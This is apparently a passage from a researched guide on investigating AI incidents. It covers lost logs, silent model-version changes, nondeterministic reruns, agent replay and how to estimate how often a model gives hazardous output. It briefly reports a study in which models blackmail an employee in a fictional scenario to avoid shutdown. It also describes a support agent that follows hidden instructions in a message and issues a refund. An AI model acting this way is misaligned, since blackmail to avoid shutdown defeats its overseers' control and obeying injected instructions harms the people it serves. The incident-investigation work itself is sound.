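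The developer could have a separate duty. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it covers events such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, not wrong advice about ibuprofen. In most cases like this one, the evidence will survive only if the deployer chose to keep it or the investigator asked for it in time.

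### Working with a gap

When a record is permanently lost, the investigator can no longer state the model's propensity in the customer's exact context, but may still be able to state it for each context the customer could have had. This is ordinary reasoning about missing data rather than a published CAST procedure.

The investigator starts by listing what the missing context could have contained. A search step might have returned the right document, an outdated version, an unrelated document or nothing at all. Search software is often more repeatable than a language model, so running the same query against a backup of that day's index may narrow the list to one. In the pharmacy case, two possibilities remain: the search returned the interaction leaflet, or it missed it.

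The investigator can then use other logs to weight the two contexts. The chain's logs from other days show that the search misses the leaflet for 10 percent of such questions, so the investigator gives the context with the leaflet a weight of 0.9 and the one without it a weight of 0.1. These are starting weights, because the dangerous answer is itself evidence about which context produced it. The investigator accounts for that evidence later, when tracing the causes. The logs should come from the same version of the search software and from similar questions. If the search tends to miss when customers misspell a drug's name, for example, the investigator should check the spelling in the surviving transcript before relying on the overall 10 percent.

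Each context then goes through the rest of the analysis separately, with its own reruns and its own measured rate. If $w_i$ is the weight of context $i$ and $p_i$ the propensity in it, the average is

$$\bar{p} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

This is the same sum as for the deployment rate, but here the weights represent the investigator's uncertainty about which single context the one customer had.

A report should give the separate figures before the average, because only the average depends on how often the context was missing. Suppose the travel company from the bridge example cannot tell whether a driver's conversation included the closure notice. The separate figures are 1 percent with the notice and 25 percent without it. If one conversation in ten lacks the notice, as before, the average is 3.4 percent. If the logs are unrepresentative and the true share is 5 or 20 percent, the average becomes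 2.2 or 5.8 percent.

The list of contexts may also be incomplete. Suppose the investigator reserves a weight of 5 percent for contexts nobody has thought of, where the propensity could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The average in the bridge example then lies between 3.2 and 8.2 percent. When the known propensities are low, even a small weight on unknown contexts can contribute more to the average than all the measured contexts combined.

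Sometimes the gap in the record makes no difference to the recommendations. If the assistant often gives the dangerous answer even with the leaflet, the chain has to change something other than the search, whichever context this customer had. If it does so only without the leaflet, repairing the search becomes the priority, and the investigator should say how much that conclusion depends on the weights.

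The missing log is also a finding. In the control structure, logs are part of the feedback the chain uses to monitor the assistant. Without a record of the retrieved text, staff who reviewed the conversation could not tell whether the assistant had ignored a warning or never received one. They may have believed that it always answered from the leaflets. A CAST investigator would record this as a feedback flaw and ask why the log did not exist. Somebody may have wanted to save storage or protect privacy, or may have assumed that the developer kept a copy. The investigator should also find out whether anyone had read the logs from other days, which already showed the misses.

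The chain could store the identifier and version of each leaflet alongside the answer, record when the search found nothing, and keep an archive of old leaflets. The next investigator could then look up exactly what the assistant had received. This need not reduce privacy much, because it would add little personal information to the conversations the chain already keeps.

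## Finding out which model version produced the output

An investigator who has recovered the whole context still needs the model version that received it. In the pharmacy case, the developer moved the alias to a different snapshot a week after the incident, so anyone who types the customer's question into the assistant today will get an answer from a different version. Nothing on the customer's screen or in the chain's own code has changed.

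### What can change while the name stays the same

A snapshot's identifier usually refers to one set of *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Other parts of the service also affect the output, and more than one company may be able to change them.

| What changes | Who can change it | Does the model identifier show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot behind an alias | Developer | Yes, if the deployer logged the snapshot's identifier and not just the alias |
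| System prompt | Deployer, or the developer in its own products | No |
| Filters on questions or answers | Either | No |
| Routing, which sends some requests to a different model | Either | Only if the reply carries the identifier of the model that answered |
| Numerical precision, or how many bits the computer uses for each number | The company that runs the model | No |
| Serving software and hardware | The company that runs the model | No |
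| Default settings, such as how long the model reasons | Either | No |

Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic says it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. But in August 2025, an update to its serving software degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours without a change in the model's name. System prompts can also change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions in 2025. The explanations given at the time were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.

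An investigator should also test a model through the same product or interface that the injured person used, because its responses can differ between them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's chat window with the programming interface (API), using API names that OpenAI documents for evaluating the chat models. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. OpenAI also routes some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and researchers cannot test that router at scale through the API.

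### How far behavior has drifted

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of drift, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had openly dated, on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52 to 10 percent.

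The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that these figures measure behavior, not capability. The first version of the study had tested only primes. When the critics tried 500 composites, the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite", so neither was doing the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites and still reported the fall to 51.1 percent. The critics had left out numbers with small factors, while the revised study included even numbers and multiples of five, so the March snapshot may have been better only on easy composites. The criticism of the programming result is stronger, because the June snapshot had put formatting marks around its code, and once Chen and colleagues removed them, its success rate was 70 percent, against 52 percent in March.

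The distinction matters less after an accident, because dangerous advice is behavior, and it harms the customer whether or not the model could have answered a differently worded question better.

The study's medical results may be more useful to an investigator. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. A company that compared only the averages would miss most of these changes, some of which were corrections and others new mistakes.

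Some of that change comes from sampling. Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on an opinion survey. The answers differed between runs on 2.8 percent of questions for one snapshot and 7.0 percent for the other, compared with 27 percent between the two snapshots. Few researchers report such a baseline. A finding of "no drift" means little unless the study states how small a change it could have detected, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that none of the several drift studies it reviews does so.

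*LLM Spirals of Delusion* gives another example of drift behind an alias. In each conversation, a simulated user drew the chatbot into delusional or conspiratorial ideas over 20 turns, and graders scored positive behaviors, such as pushing back, and negative ones, such as reinforcing the delusion. In an earlier benchmark's run in mid-August 2025, the alias for GPT-5's chat model showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive across 14 opening prompts. In early October, the same alias showed roughly the reverse on the same prompts. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and different teams ran the two tests. But the GPT-4o alias scored about the same in both months, so different methods probably don't explain the reversal.

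To find out how common unannounced changes are, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 *endpoints* (each is one model as served by one company) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, using a threshold high enough to exclude small shifts. All but three affected models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

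### Faults that affect part of the traffic

A fault in serving software may affect only some requests, so two customers can use the same snapshot on the same day and face different risks. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three such faults. In one, Anthropic's routing software began sending about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer contexts on August 5, 2025. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 raised that share, which peaked at 16 percent two days later. The 16 percent figure is for the worst single hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

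About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. Routing was "sticky", meaning that after one message went to the wrong server, the next ones in the conversation tended to go there too. An investigator who reran a question a hundred times during those weeks might have reached only the right servers.

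The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected the sampling step. Some parts of the software used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable, and the software sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration.

The bridge example shows how much damage this could do. If the software loses "closed", the most probable token, the probability of "open" rises from 20 to 67 percent and that of "icy" from 10 to 33 percent. Half of the "icy" replies are dangerous, so the propensity goes from 25 percent to 67 + 17, or about 83 percent, although the weights, the context and the temperature are the same. Now suppose that 16 percent of requests reach servers with this fault. The average propensity is

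$$0.84 \times 0.25 + 0.16 \times 0.83 \approx 0.34$$

The faulty servers handle 16 percent of the requests but produce about 39 percent of the dangerous answers. An investigator who knows such a fault was active should therefore ask the developer which server handled the customer's request.

Anthropic took weeks to identify these faults. Its evaluations missed the problems that users described, and its privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The public record at the time, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), listed dates and affected models but not the shares of traffic.

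In 2026 the changes were in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes that did not affect the API:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays. A notice in the product told users about it.
- On March 26, it released a feature that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful.
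- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. When engineers later removed lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop.

Anthropic had reversed all three by April 20. A deployer that edits its own system prompt can easily make the same mistake, and the edit will not appear in the developer's records.

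There may also be no single change that explains the output. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that, after complaints about OpenAI's programming assistant, the Codex team found a mixture of shifts in behavior and smaller problems, but no large fault that explained the complaints.

### Establishing the version after an incident

The investigator should first look in the deployer's log for the snapshot identifier returned with the reply. If the log contains only the alias, the developer can supply a history of which snapshots the alias pointed to. The investigator should ask exactly when each change happened and whether the developer switched everyone at once or served both snapshots for a while.

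The investigator should next put every known change on one timeline: the deployer's software releases and prompt edits, the developer's change log, and both companies' status pages. Status pages are useful mostly for their dates. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), for example, listed a time and three affected API components when it opened on October 27, but no cause. Companies update these entries, so the investigator should save a copy of each version.

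Some developers also return a *response fingerprint*, a short code that stands for the configuration that produced the reply. OpenAI introduced one in 2023. If two replies have different fingerprints, the configuration changed, but the codes don't show how. Matching fingerprints rule out only the kinds of change that the developer chose to have the fingerprint reflect.

These records all depend on what companies wrote down or are willing to share. A deployer can collect independent evidence by sending the same test prompts every day and storing the replies, but it has to start before the incident. Chauvin and colleagues developed a version that would cost about 14 cents a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and request the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method averages them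 over many requests and compares the averages from two periods. In tests, it could detect a single step of *fine-tuning*, or further training on a small set of examples.

However, only 23 percent of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. The method searches for prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model visibly shifts how often each appears. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses text alone. An alarm from Chauvin and colleagues' method does not show whether the company changed the model or the machines that run it.

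A developer that still has both candidate snapshots can also use the harmful reply as evidence. Its exact wording can strongly indicate which snapshot produced it, even though that wording is mostly chance. Suppose the old snapshot gives each token of a 300-token reply a probability of 0.90, and the new one gives each 0.85. The reply is then (0.90/0.85)^300, or about 28 million, times as probable under the old snapshot as under the new one. This is ordinary statistical reasoning, not a published CAST step. It requires the original settings and either the full context or a separate calculation for each possible context. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related test, which checks how highly a trusted copy of the model ranks the tokens a service returned.

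### Comparing two models by their answers

Without log probabilities or a cooperative developer, an investigator can still compare two sets of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for this purpose. The reference replies might come from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts and use the same settings for both models. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with a temperature of 1 and a limit of 50 tokens.
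2. Collect about ten replies to each prompt from each model, or 250 per model.
3. Take two replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Do this for every such pair.
4. Average the counts for pairs within the reference replies ($\bar{k}_{PP}$), within the other model's replies ($\bar{k}_{QQ}$), and between the two groups ($\bar{k}_{PQ}$). The test statistic is

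$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

5. Shuffle all the replies into two random groups, calculate $D$ again, and repeat many times. If fewer than, say, 5 percent of the shuffles give a $D$ at least as large as the real one, conclude that the models differ.

Suppose the old travel assistant replies "Bridge closed today" and "Bridge closed tonight", and the new one replies "Road open today" and "Road open tonight". If each word is a token, replies from the same assistant match in two positions, and those from different assistants match in half a position on average, so $D$ is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both assistants drew from the same distribution, $D$ would average zero. But there are only three ways to divide four replies into two pairs, so the real division would give the largest $D$ a third of the time by chance. The test needs many more replies before such a difference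 is good evidence that the assistants differ.

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. With ten replies per prompt, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4 percent against models with a hidden watermark in their text or with *quantized* weights, which use fewer bits per number. Their test detected nearly every swap between unrelated models, but was much weaker when the only difference was 16-bit rather than 32-bit precision. In the summer of 2024 they used it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had released.

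*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported worse results. The test's power to detect quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to 5 percent, which is about what random alarms would achieve at a 5 percent threshold. Different serving software could also set off the test when the model was the same. A company that ran the test daily at that threshold could expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

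Even a correct result doesn't show whether the model became more dangerous. A new snapshot might give the same advice in different words, or its rate of dangerous answers might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which would add only two or three such answers to a sample of 250. Choosing relevant prompts helps. Gao and colleagues found more mismatches with programming tasks and general instructions than with Wikipedia passages, so a pharmacy should test with questions about medicines. To compare the hazard itself, the investigator has to measure the rate of dangerous answers on each snapshot.

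### Retired snapshots

Developers eventually stop serving old snapshots. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticized OpenAI in 2023 for keeping its snapshots available for only a few months. If the developer has released the weights, anyone with a copy and enough hardware can still run the model. However, the 11 mismatched Llama endpoints show that the same weights can behave differently on another company's system. If the weights have not been released, the investigator depends on the developer or on a cloud company that still hosts the snapshot.

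In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That preserves the evidence but doesn't give outsiders the right to use it, so an investigator would still have to ask Anthropic to run the tests or provide temporary access. A request to preserve evidence should name the snapshot and ask the developer to keep it running, or at least to keep the serving software, settings and filters along with the weights. A deployer can negotiate for access to the model before signing its contract, when it has more leverage than it will after an accident.

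### The deployer's outdated process model

In CAST terms, the deployer is a controller, and its process model includes which language model it is running and how that model behaves. The deployer gets this information by testing before launch. If the developer later points the alias to a different version and the deployer receives no notice, the process model becomes out of date, and staff may keep relying on test results for a version they are no longer using.

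Leveson writes that accidents usually follow some change, planned or unplanned, in the system or its environment. She finds that companies too often skip their review procedures for planned changes or follow them loosely. For unplanned changes, she recommends warning signs based on the assumptions behind the design's safety. Moving an alias is a planned change for the developer but can be an unplanned one for the deployer, who may not know about it. The investigator should therefore ask what the developer tested and whom it told, and who at the deployer was supposed to read the notices and repeat the safety tests.

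The assumption in this case is that the model answering customers is the one the deployer tested. The deployer can check this automatically by comparing the identifier on every reply with the one from its tests. To catch changes that the identifier doesn't show, it can ask the model a set of drug questions every day. The usual measures of a software service would not be enough, because an assistant can answer every request quickly and without an error message while its advice gets worse. Leveson points out a similar problem in the process industries, which watch for leaks, although leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades.

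The deployer can also request a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. It then decides when to change versions, but it gets the developer's improvements later and still has to test a replacement before the developer retires the old snapshot. An investigator who finds that a deployer used an alias should ask why. The alias may have been the default in the developer's sample code, or nobody may have had time to test each new release.

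In the pharmacy case, the developer's records show that the alias still pointed to the old snapshot on the day of the incident. The alias's later move to the new snapshot cannot have contributed to the customer's injury, but it would have misled anyone who tested the assistant afterward through the alias. The developer agrees to give the investigators access to both snapshots under their own identifiers. The investigators need the old one to explain the answer the customer received and the new one to find out what the chain's customers are hearing now, since the two may give the dangerous answer at different rates.

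## Running the same input again and reading the result

With the old snapshot available, the pharmacy investigators can rerun the customer's conversation on the model that answered it. They might want to reproduce the exact answer, show that the model can give an answer of that kind, or measure how often it does. These aims need different setups, and "we couldn't reproduce it" could mean that any one of them failed.

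Suppose the travel company from the bridge example sets the temperature to zero so that its reruns are repeatable. The assistant then always picks the most probable token, "closed", and every rerun is safe. But drivers used the assistant at temperature 1, where its propensity for the hazardous output is 25 percent, so the reruns are consistent but don't show how the assistant behaved for drivers.

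A single hazardous reply shows that the output is possible, provided the version, context and settings match those of the incident. Rerunning the input is unnecessary if the deployer's log contains the reply, but it can help when the only evidence is a screenshot that the deployer disputes. The investigator should report how many attempts it took, and shouldn't reword the question until the assistant produces a hazardous reply, because a reworded question is a different context.

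### Why the exact output rarely comes back

Sampling software generates random numbers from a starting number called the *seed*. Reusing the seed reproduces those numbers, but that is possible only if somebody recorded it, and the reply may still differ. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe resending identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company. None of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched, though all 34 calls matched on a server they controlled.

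Replies also vary at temperature zero, where the software makes no random draws, because of rounding. If a computer keeps only three digits of each number, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model adds long lists of numbers with more digits, but those sums are rounded too, so the order of the additions slightly changes the token scores.

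That order depends mainly on how busy the server is, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. When two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, a tiny change in their scores can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the reply follows from the new token.

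Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other 8 as New York City. The engineers reran the test with *batch-invariant* code, which adds the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

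The new code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang now offer deterministic modes, but these can also be slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request that needs determinism can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56 percent.

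By November 2026 most of that slowdown was gone. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the fast code and held constant only the few choices that otherwise depend on the batch. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the existing deterministic modes. They also found that with ordinary software, a change in server load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school math problems.

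A mode labeled deterministic may still give different results for the same input. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four such configurations of vLLM and SGLang on a small model, Gemma3-4B. In all four, the scores for the same text sometimes changed with the batch size, how the server split the prompt, or whether it reused earlier calculations. Scores from the system they built matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

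Switching on a deterministic mode afterward would make the reruns match one another, but an investigator still couldn't rely on them to reproduce the customer's answer. The model produced that answer on the software running that day, in a batch with other people's requests, and the deployer has no record of those requests.

Rounding matters much less when the investigator is measuring a rate. If it moves a token's probability from 0.200 to 0.201, the propensity hardly changes. But at temperature zero, rounding may be the only source of variation, so the investigator should spread the reruns over busy and quiet hours on the same service.

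### What an exact replay leaves out

If the travel company recorded everything, including the random numbers, every replay would produce the same directions that sent the driver onto the bridge, whether the propensity was 25 percent or one in a million. An exact replay therefore gives no information about how likely the output was.

Running the same input again helps investigators check whether they have reconstructed the original context, model snapshot and settings correctly. If a 300-token reply comes back word for word at temperature 1, they almost certainly have.

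Developers can also replay a recorded reply without running the model, to test the software around it. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record each model call, tool call and routing decision, then replay some of them from the record while new code handles the rest. In one of their six small test incidents, an agent that should have sold about $1,000 of stock misread the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. When they replayed the recorded order into a trading tool with a new limit, the tool blocked it. A pharmacy chain could test a new answer filter on the warfarin reply in the same way, though the test would cover only that one wording.

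### Restoring what an agent worked with

An agent changes its environment as it works, and its later steps depend on those changes. If it deleted the wrong folder on Monday, a rerun on Tuesday starts without the folder and can't repeat the mistake. Investigators therefore have to use the same prompt and restore the files, databases, web pages, account permissions and sometimes the clock to their state before the original run.

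Investigators also have to recreate any fault that was present during the incident. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that normally looks up a person's order history but sometimes hits a limit on the number of lookups and gives generic advice instead. If investigators reran the same input at a quiet hour, the lookup would probably work and the agent would give good advice.

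*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the environment is frozen or the tools respond by set rules. The result of a live rerun can differ because the agent's behavior changed or because the world did. A controlled replay rules out changes in the world, but saved responses alone aren't enough for one, because the agent may make a request it didn't make the first time, and the investigator needs a rule for what the tool returns then. If the agent can modify its simulated environment, the investigator must also reset it between attempts.

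Runs can reach the same final answer through different steps. Khatchadourian gave Claude Sonnet 4 each of 50 invented data problems three times. The model reached the same decision all three times on 84 percent of the problems, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26 percent. On one problem, it decided to quarantine a faulty record in all three runs, but called the tool that alerts a human in only one. A CAST investigator might care more about the missing alerts than about the matching decisions.

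Some newer tools automate part of the restoration. *AgentRewind* (2026) takes the steps before a chosen point from the log, returns the files to their recorded state and runs everything after that point live. *Planarian* (2026) can save and restore an agent's local and remote environments. Any of these methods can miss something that nobody thought to save. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a faithful replay requires a record of every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.

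Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how easily a gap in a saved state can go unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls failed at random, and restored five copies of each. In all 24 cases, the copies were identical to the saved state and behaved identically to one another. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 cases when 5 percent of tool calls failed, and in 20 cases when 20 percent did. The saved state left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Restoring that position as well made every copy match the original run.

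Investigators should compare a restored run with the original log, not just with other restored runs. To measure a propensity, however, they need new random numbers for each rerun, because a hundred reruns with the same tool failures are evidence about only one pattern of failures.

The reruns also need a sandbox, or substitutes for any tools that affect the outside world. Otherwise, an investigator who reruns a refund agent a hundred times could pay out a hundred refunds. The pharmacy assistant is simpler to rerun because it only searches leaflets, so the investigators can put the leaflet text directly into the context or leave it out.

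### Finding where the dangerous answer became likely

Rerunning an input repeatedly from the beginning gives a single rate of hazardous output. To find where in the transcript that rate rose, investigators can keep the transcript up to a given point, resample only the rest several times, and have a judge count the hazardous endings. They then repeat this from successive points.

Suppose the travel assistant told a driver that the bridge was "icy but passable". The chance of a dangerous reply was 25 percent before "icy", 50 percent after it, and 100 percent after "but passable". The last figure is always 100 percent in an incident, so the useful information is the starting figure and which words raise it.

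*Thought Anchors* (2025) applied this method to reasoning traces and drew 100 continuations at each sentence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used it on a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. For each of four models, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail.

Some of the traces contained alarming sentences about the model's own survival. When Macar and colleagues removed such a sentence and resampled the rest of the trace, the idea soon stopped reappearing and the rate of blackmail hardly changed, even though a reader would probably pick out these sentences as the cause. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Other ideas often reappeared later in the trace, so the researchers could measure an idea's effect only after resampling until it was gone from the whole trace.

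They also found that handwritten changes can give misleading results. Sentences they wrote to discourage blackmail, or copied from other traces, had little effect on average. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An investigator who wants to know whether a thought about bleeding would have changed the warfarin answer should therefore draw many continuations and study those that mention bleeding, instead of writing the sentence by hand.

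For agents, the units can be whole steps. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a support agent that reads a message with hidden instructions, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Redrawing the decision step may prevent the refund. Redrawing the confirmation makes no difference, because the refund has already been issued. Redrawing an early, irrelevant step can seem to help, but only because the agent then makes the later decision again. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a redraw still changes the rate of bad outcomes. The method found the right step in simple artificial examples with a known answer. AI judges that only read the transcript do badly at this task, and the best accuracy on one benchmark was about 14 percent.

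The outcome is often settled early. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) that reasoning models typically move from passing guesses to a stable answer well before the trace ends, often in a single step. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that even a very short opening usually determined whether the model would refuse a request, and later reasoning rarely changed that.

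There may also be no turning point. When Macar and colleagues gave a model a misleading hint about a multiple-choice question, the hint's influence usually built up gradually over the trace, which never mentioned it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes use a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning to predict whether it would call a tool. A jump in the rate therefore shows where the text settled the outcome, but the model's computation may have settled it earlier.

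This method requires an interface that accepts a half-finished reply. With a reasoning model, it also requires the original trace, which the developer may not release. At 100 continuations per sentence, a 50-sentence trace takes 5,000 runs, so it makes sense to start with a few widely spaced points and then test more points between those where the rate of hazardous output jumps.

### Counting the hazardous replies

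*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of errors across repeated runs, put 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's speech transcription model, Whisper, twice in the spring of 2023. For 187 of them, or 1.4 percent, Whisper added words that nobody had spoken. It did so in both runs for 125 recordings and in only one run for the other 62.

The invented words usually differed between runs. After its transcription of one speaker's "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a line about softened butter in the first run and one about egg wash in the second. But for 250 of the 312 transcriptions with invented text (80 percent), the other run of the same recording also contained some. An investigator looking for the same words would have missed this pattern and called the error irreproducible. The risk was concentrated in a small number of recordings, and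 it was higher for people who paused longer, as many people with the language disorder aphasia do.

These figures are approximate. Koenecke and colleagues found the errors by looking for differences between the two runs, so they would have missed invented text that came out the same both times. For some recordings the runs were also a month apart, so the service may have changed between them.

Part of the variation came from Whisper's default setting, which starts at temperature zero but retries at higher temperatures, up to 1, if the output looks unreliable. In the GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR*, turning off these retries made the output identical across runs but replaced more than half of a news broadcast with repeated text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that Whisper's widely used large-v3 version still invents speech, producing words for 26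 of 42 recordings of an empty room.

In the pharmacy case, the investigators start with the likelier of the two possible contexts, the one that includes the interaction leaflet. They run the customer's conversation 20 times on the old snapshot with the chain's original settings, and none of the replies says that ibuprofen is safe. If the propensity is $p$, the chance of 20 safe replies in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. That is 82 percent for a propensity of 1 percent, and still 36 percent for a propensity of 5 percent. It falls to 5 percent when

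$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

If none of 20 reruns produces the dangerous answer, the propensity in this context could still be as high as 13.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An assistant that gave the dangerous answer to one customer in ten would pass this test about one time in eight.

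## Estimating how often the hazardous output occurs

After 20 safe reruns, the pharmacy investigators still could not rule out a propensity as high as 13.9 percent. Thousands of runs would narrow that range, but investigators first have to decide what counts as hazardous, which contexts to use, how many samples to draw and who judges them. If they make these choices after reading the replies, they can easily settle on the ones that give the answer they expected. CAST has no procedure for estimating how often an output occurs, so the methods in this section come from statistics, medicine and AI testing.

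### What to count, and in which contexts

The definition of a hazardous output should follow from the hazard, which in the pharmacy case is advice that a dangerous drug combination is safe. "Yes, you can take both" clearly counts. Replies such as "one tablet should be fine" or "ibuprofen is usually safe, but ask your pharmacist" are less clear, so the investigators need a written rule for them before they start. They might count every reply that a customer could reasonably read as permission, even if a warning follows. The rule has to stay the same for every context and snapshot, or the rates won't be comparable.

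A narrow definition takes little compute to apply but can miss most of the hazard. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used three measures of how readily models gave instructions for making dangerous substances: the probability of one fixed sentence, the probability of a key word within that sentence, and the share of sampled replies that contained the key word anywhere. The fixed sentence takes the least compute to check, because one pass through the model gives its probability, but this measure leaves out the same instructions in different words.

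The right context to sample from depends on which rate the investigator wants. To estimate the propensity in one customer's conversation, the investigator should use that conversation in every run. This design can't estimate the rate across a deployment, because thousands of samples from one prompt give a precise figure for that prompt and no information about other prompts.

In the bridge example, the deployment rate is 3.4 percent, but an investigator who runs a single conversation 2,000 times will get a figure near 1 percent or near 25 percent, depending on whether it includes the closure notice. With $K$ randomly chosen conversations and $n$ runs of each, the typical error of the estimate (its standard error) is

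$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{v}{Kn}}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the propensity between conversations, and $v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, which measures how much the outcome varies between runs of the same conversation. Running the same conversations more times shrinks only the second term. The table shows the effect for 2,000 runs.

| Conversations | Runs of each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
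| 1 | 2,000 | 7.2 percentage points |
| 20 | 100 | 1.7 percentage points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.4 percentage points |

Researchers who treat trials that share a prompt as independent can be badly overconfident. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, ran many trials with the same prompt. Intervals that accounted for the shared prompts were typically 4.1 times as wide as intervals that did not, and 7.6 times as wide when the study pooled all the models.

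A small change of wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had the model Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models that would answer them. Phi-4, a small open model, had a propensity of about 1 in a million to answer harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but the most dangerous rewording raised that to 19 percent. The propensity may vary less for questions about medicines, because this was the worst of 25 versions of a request that the model normally refuses. But an investigator shouldn't assume that the injured customer's wording is typical.

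### How many samples to draw

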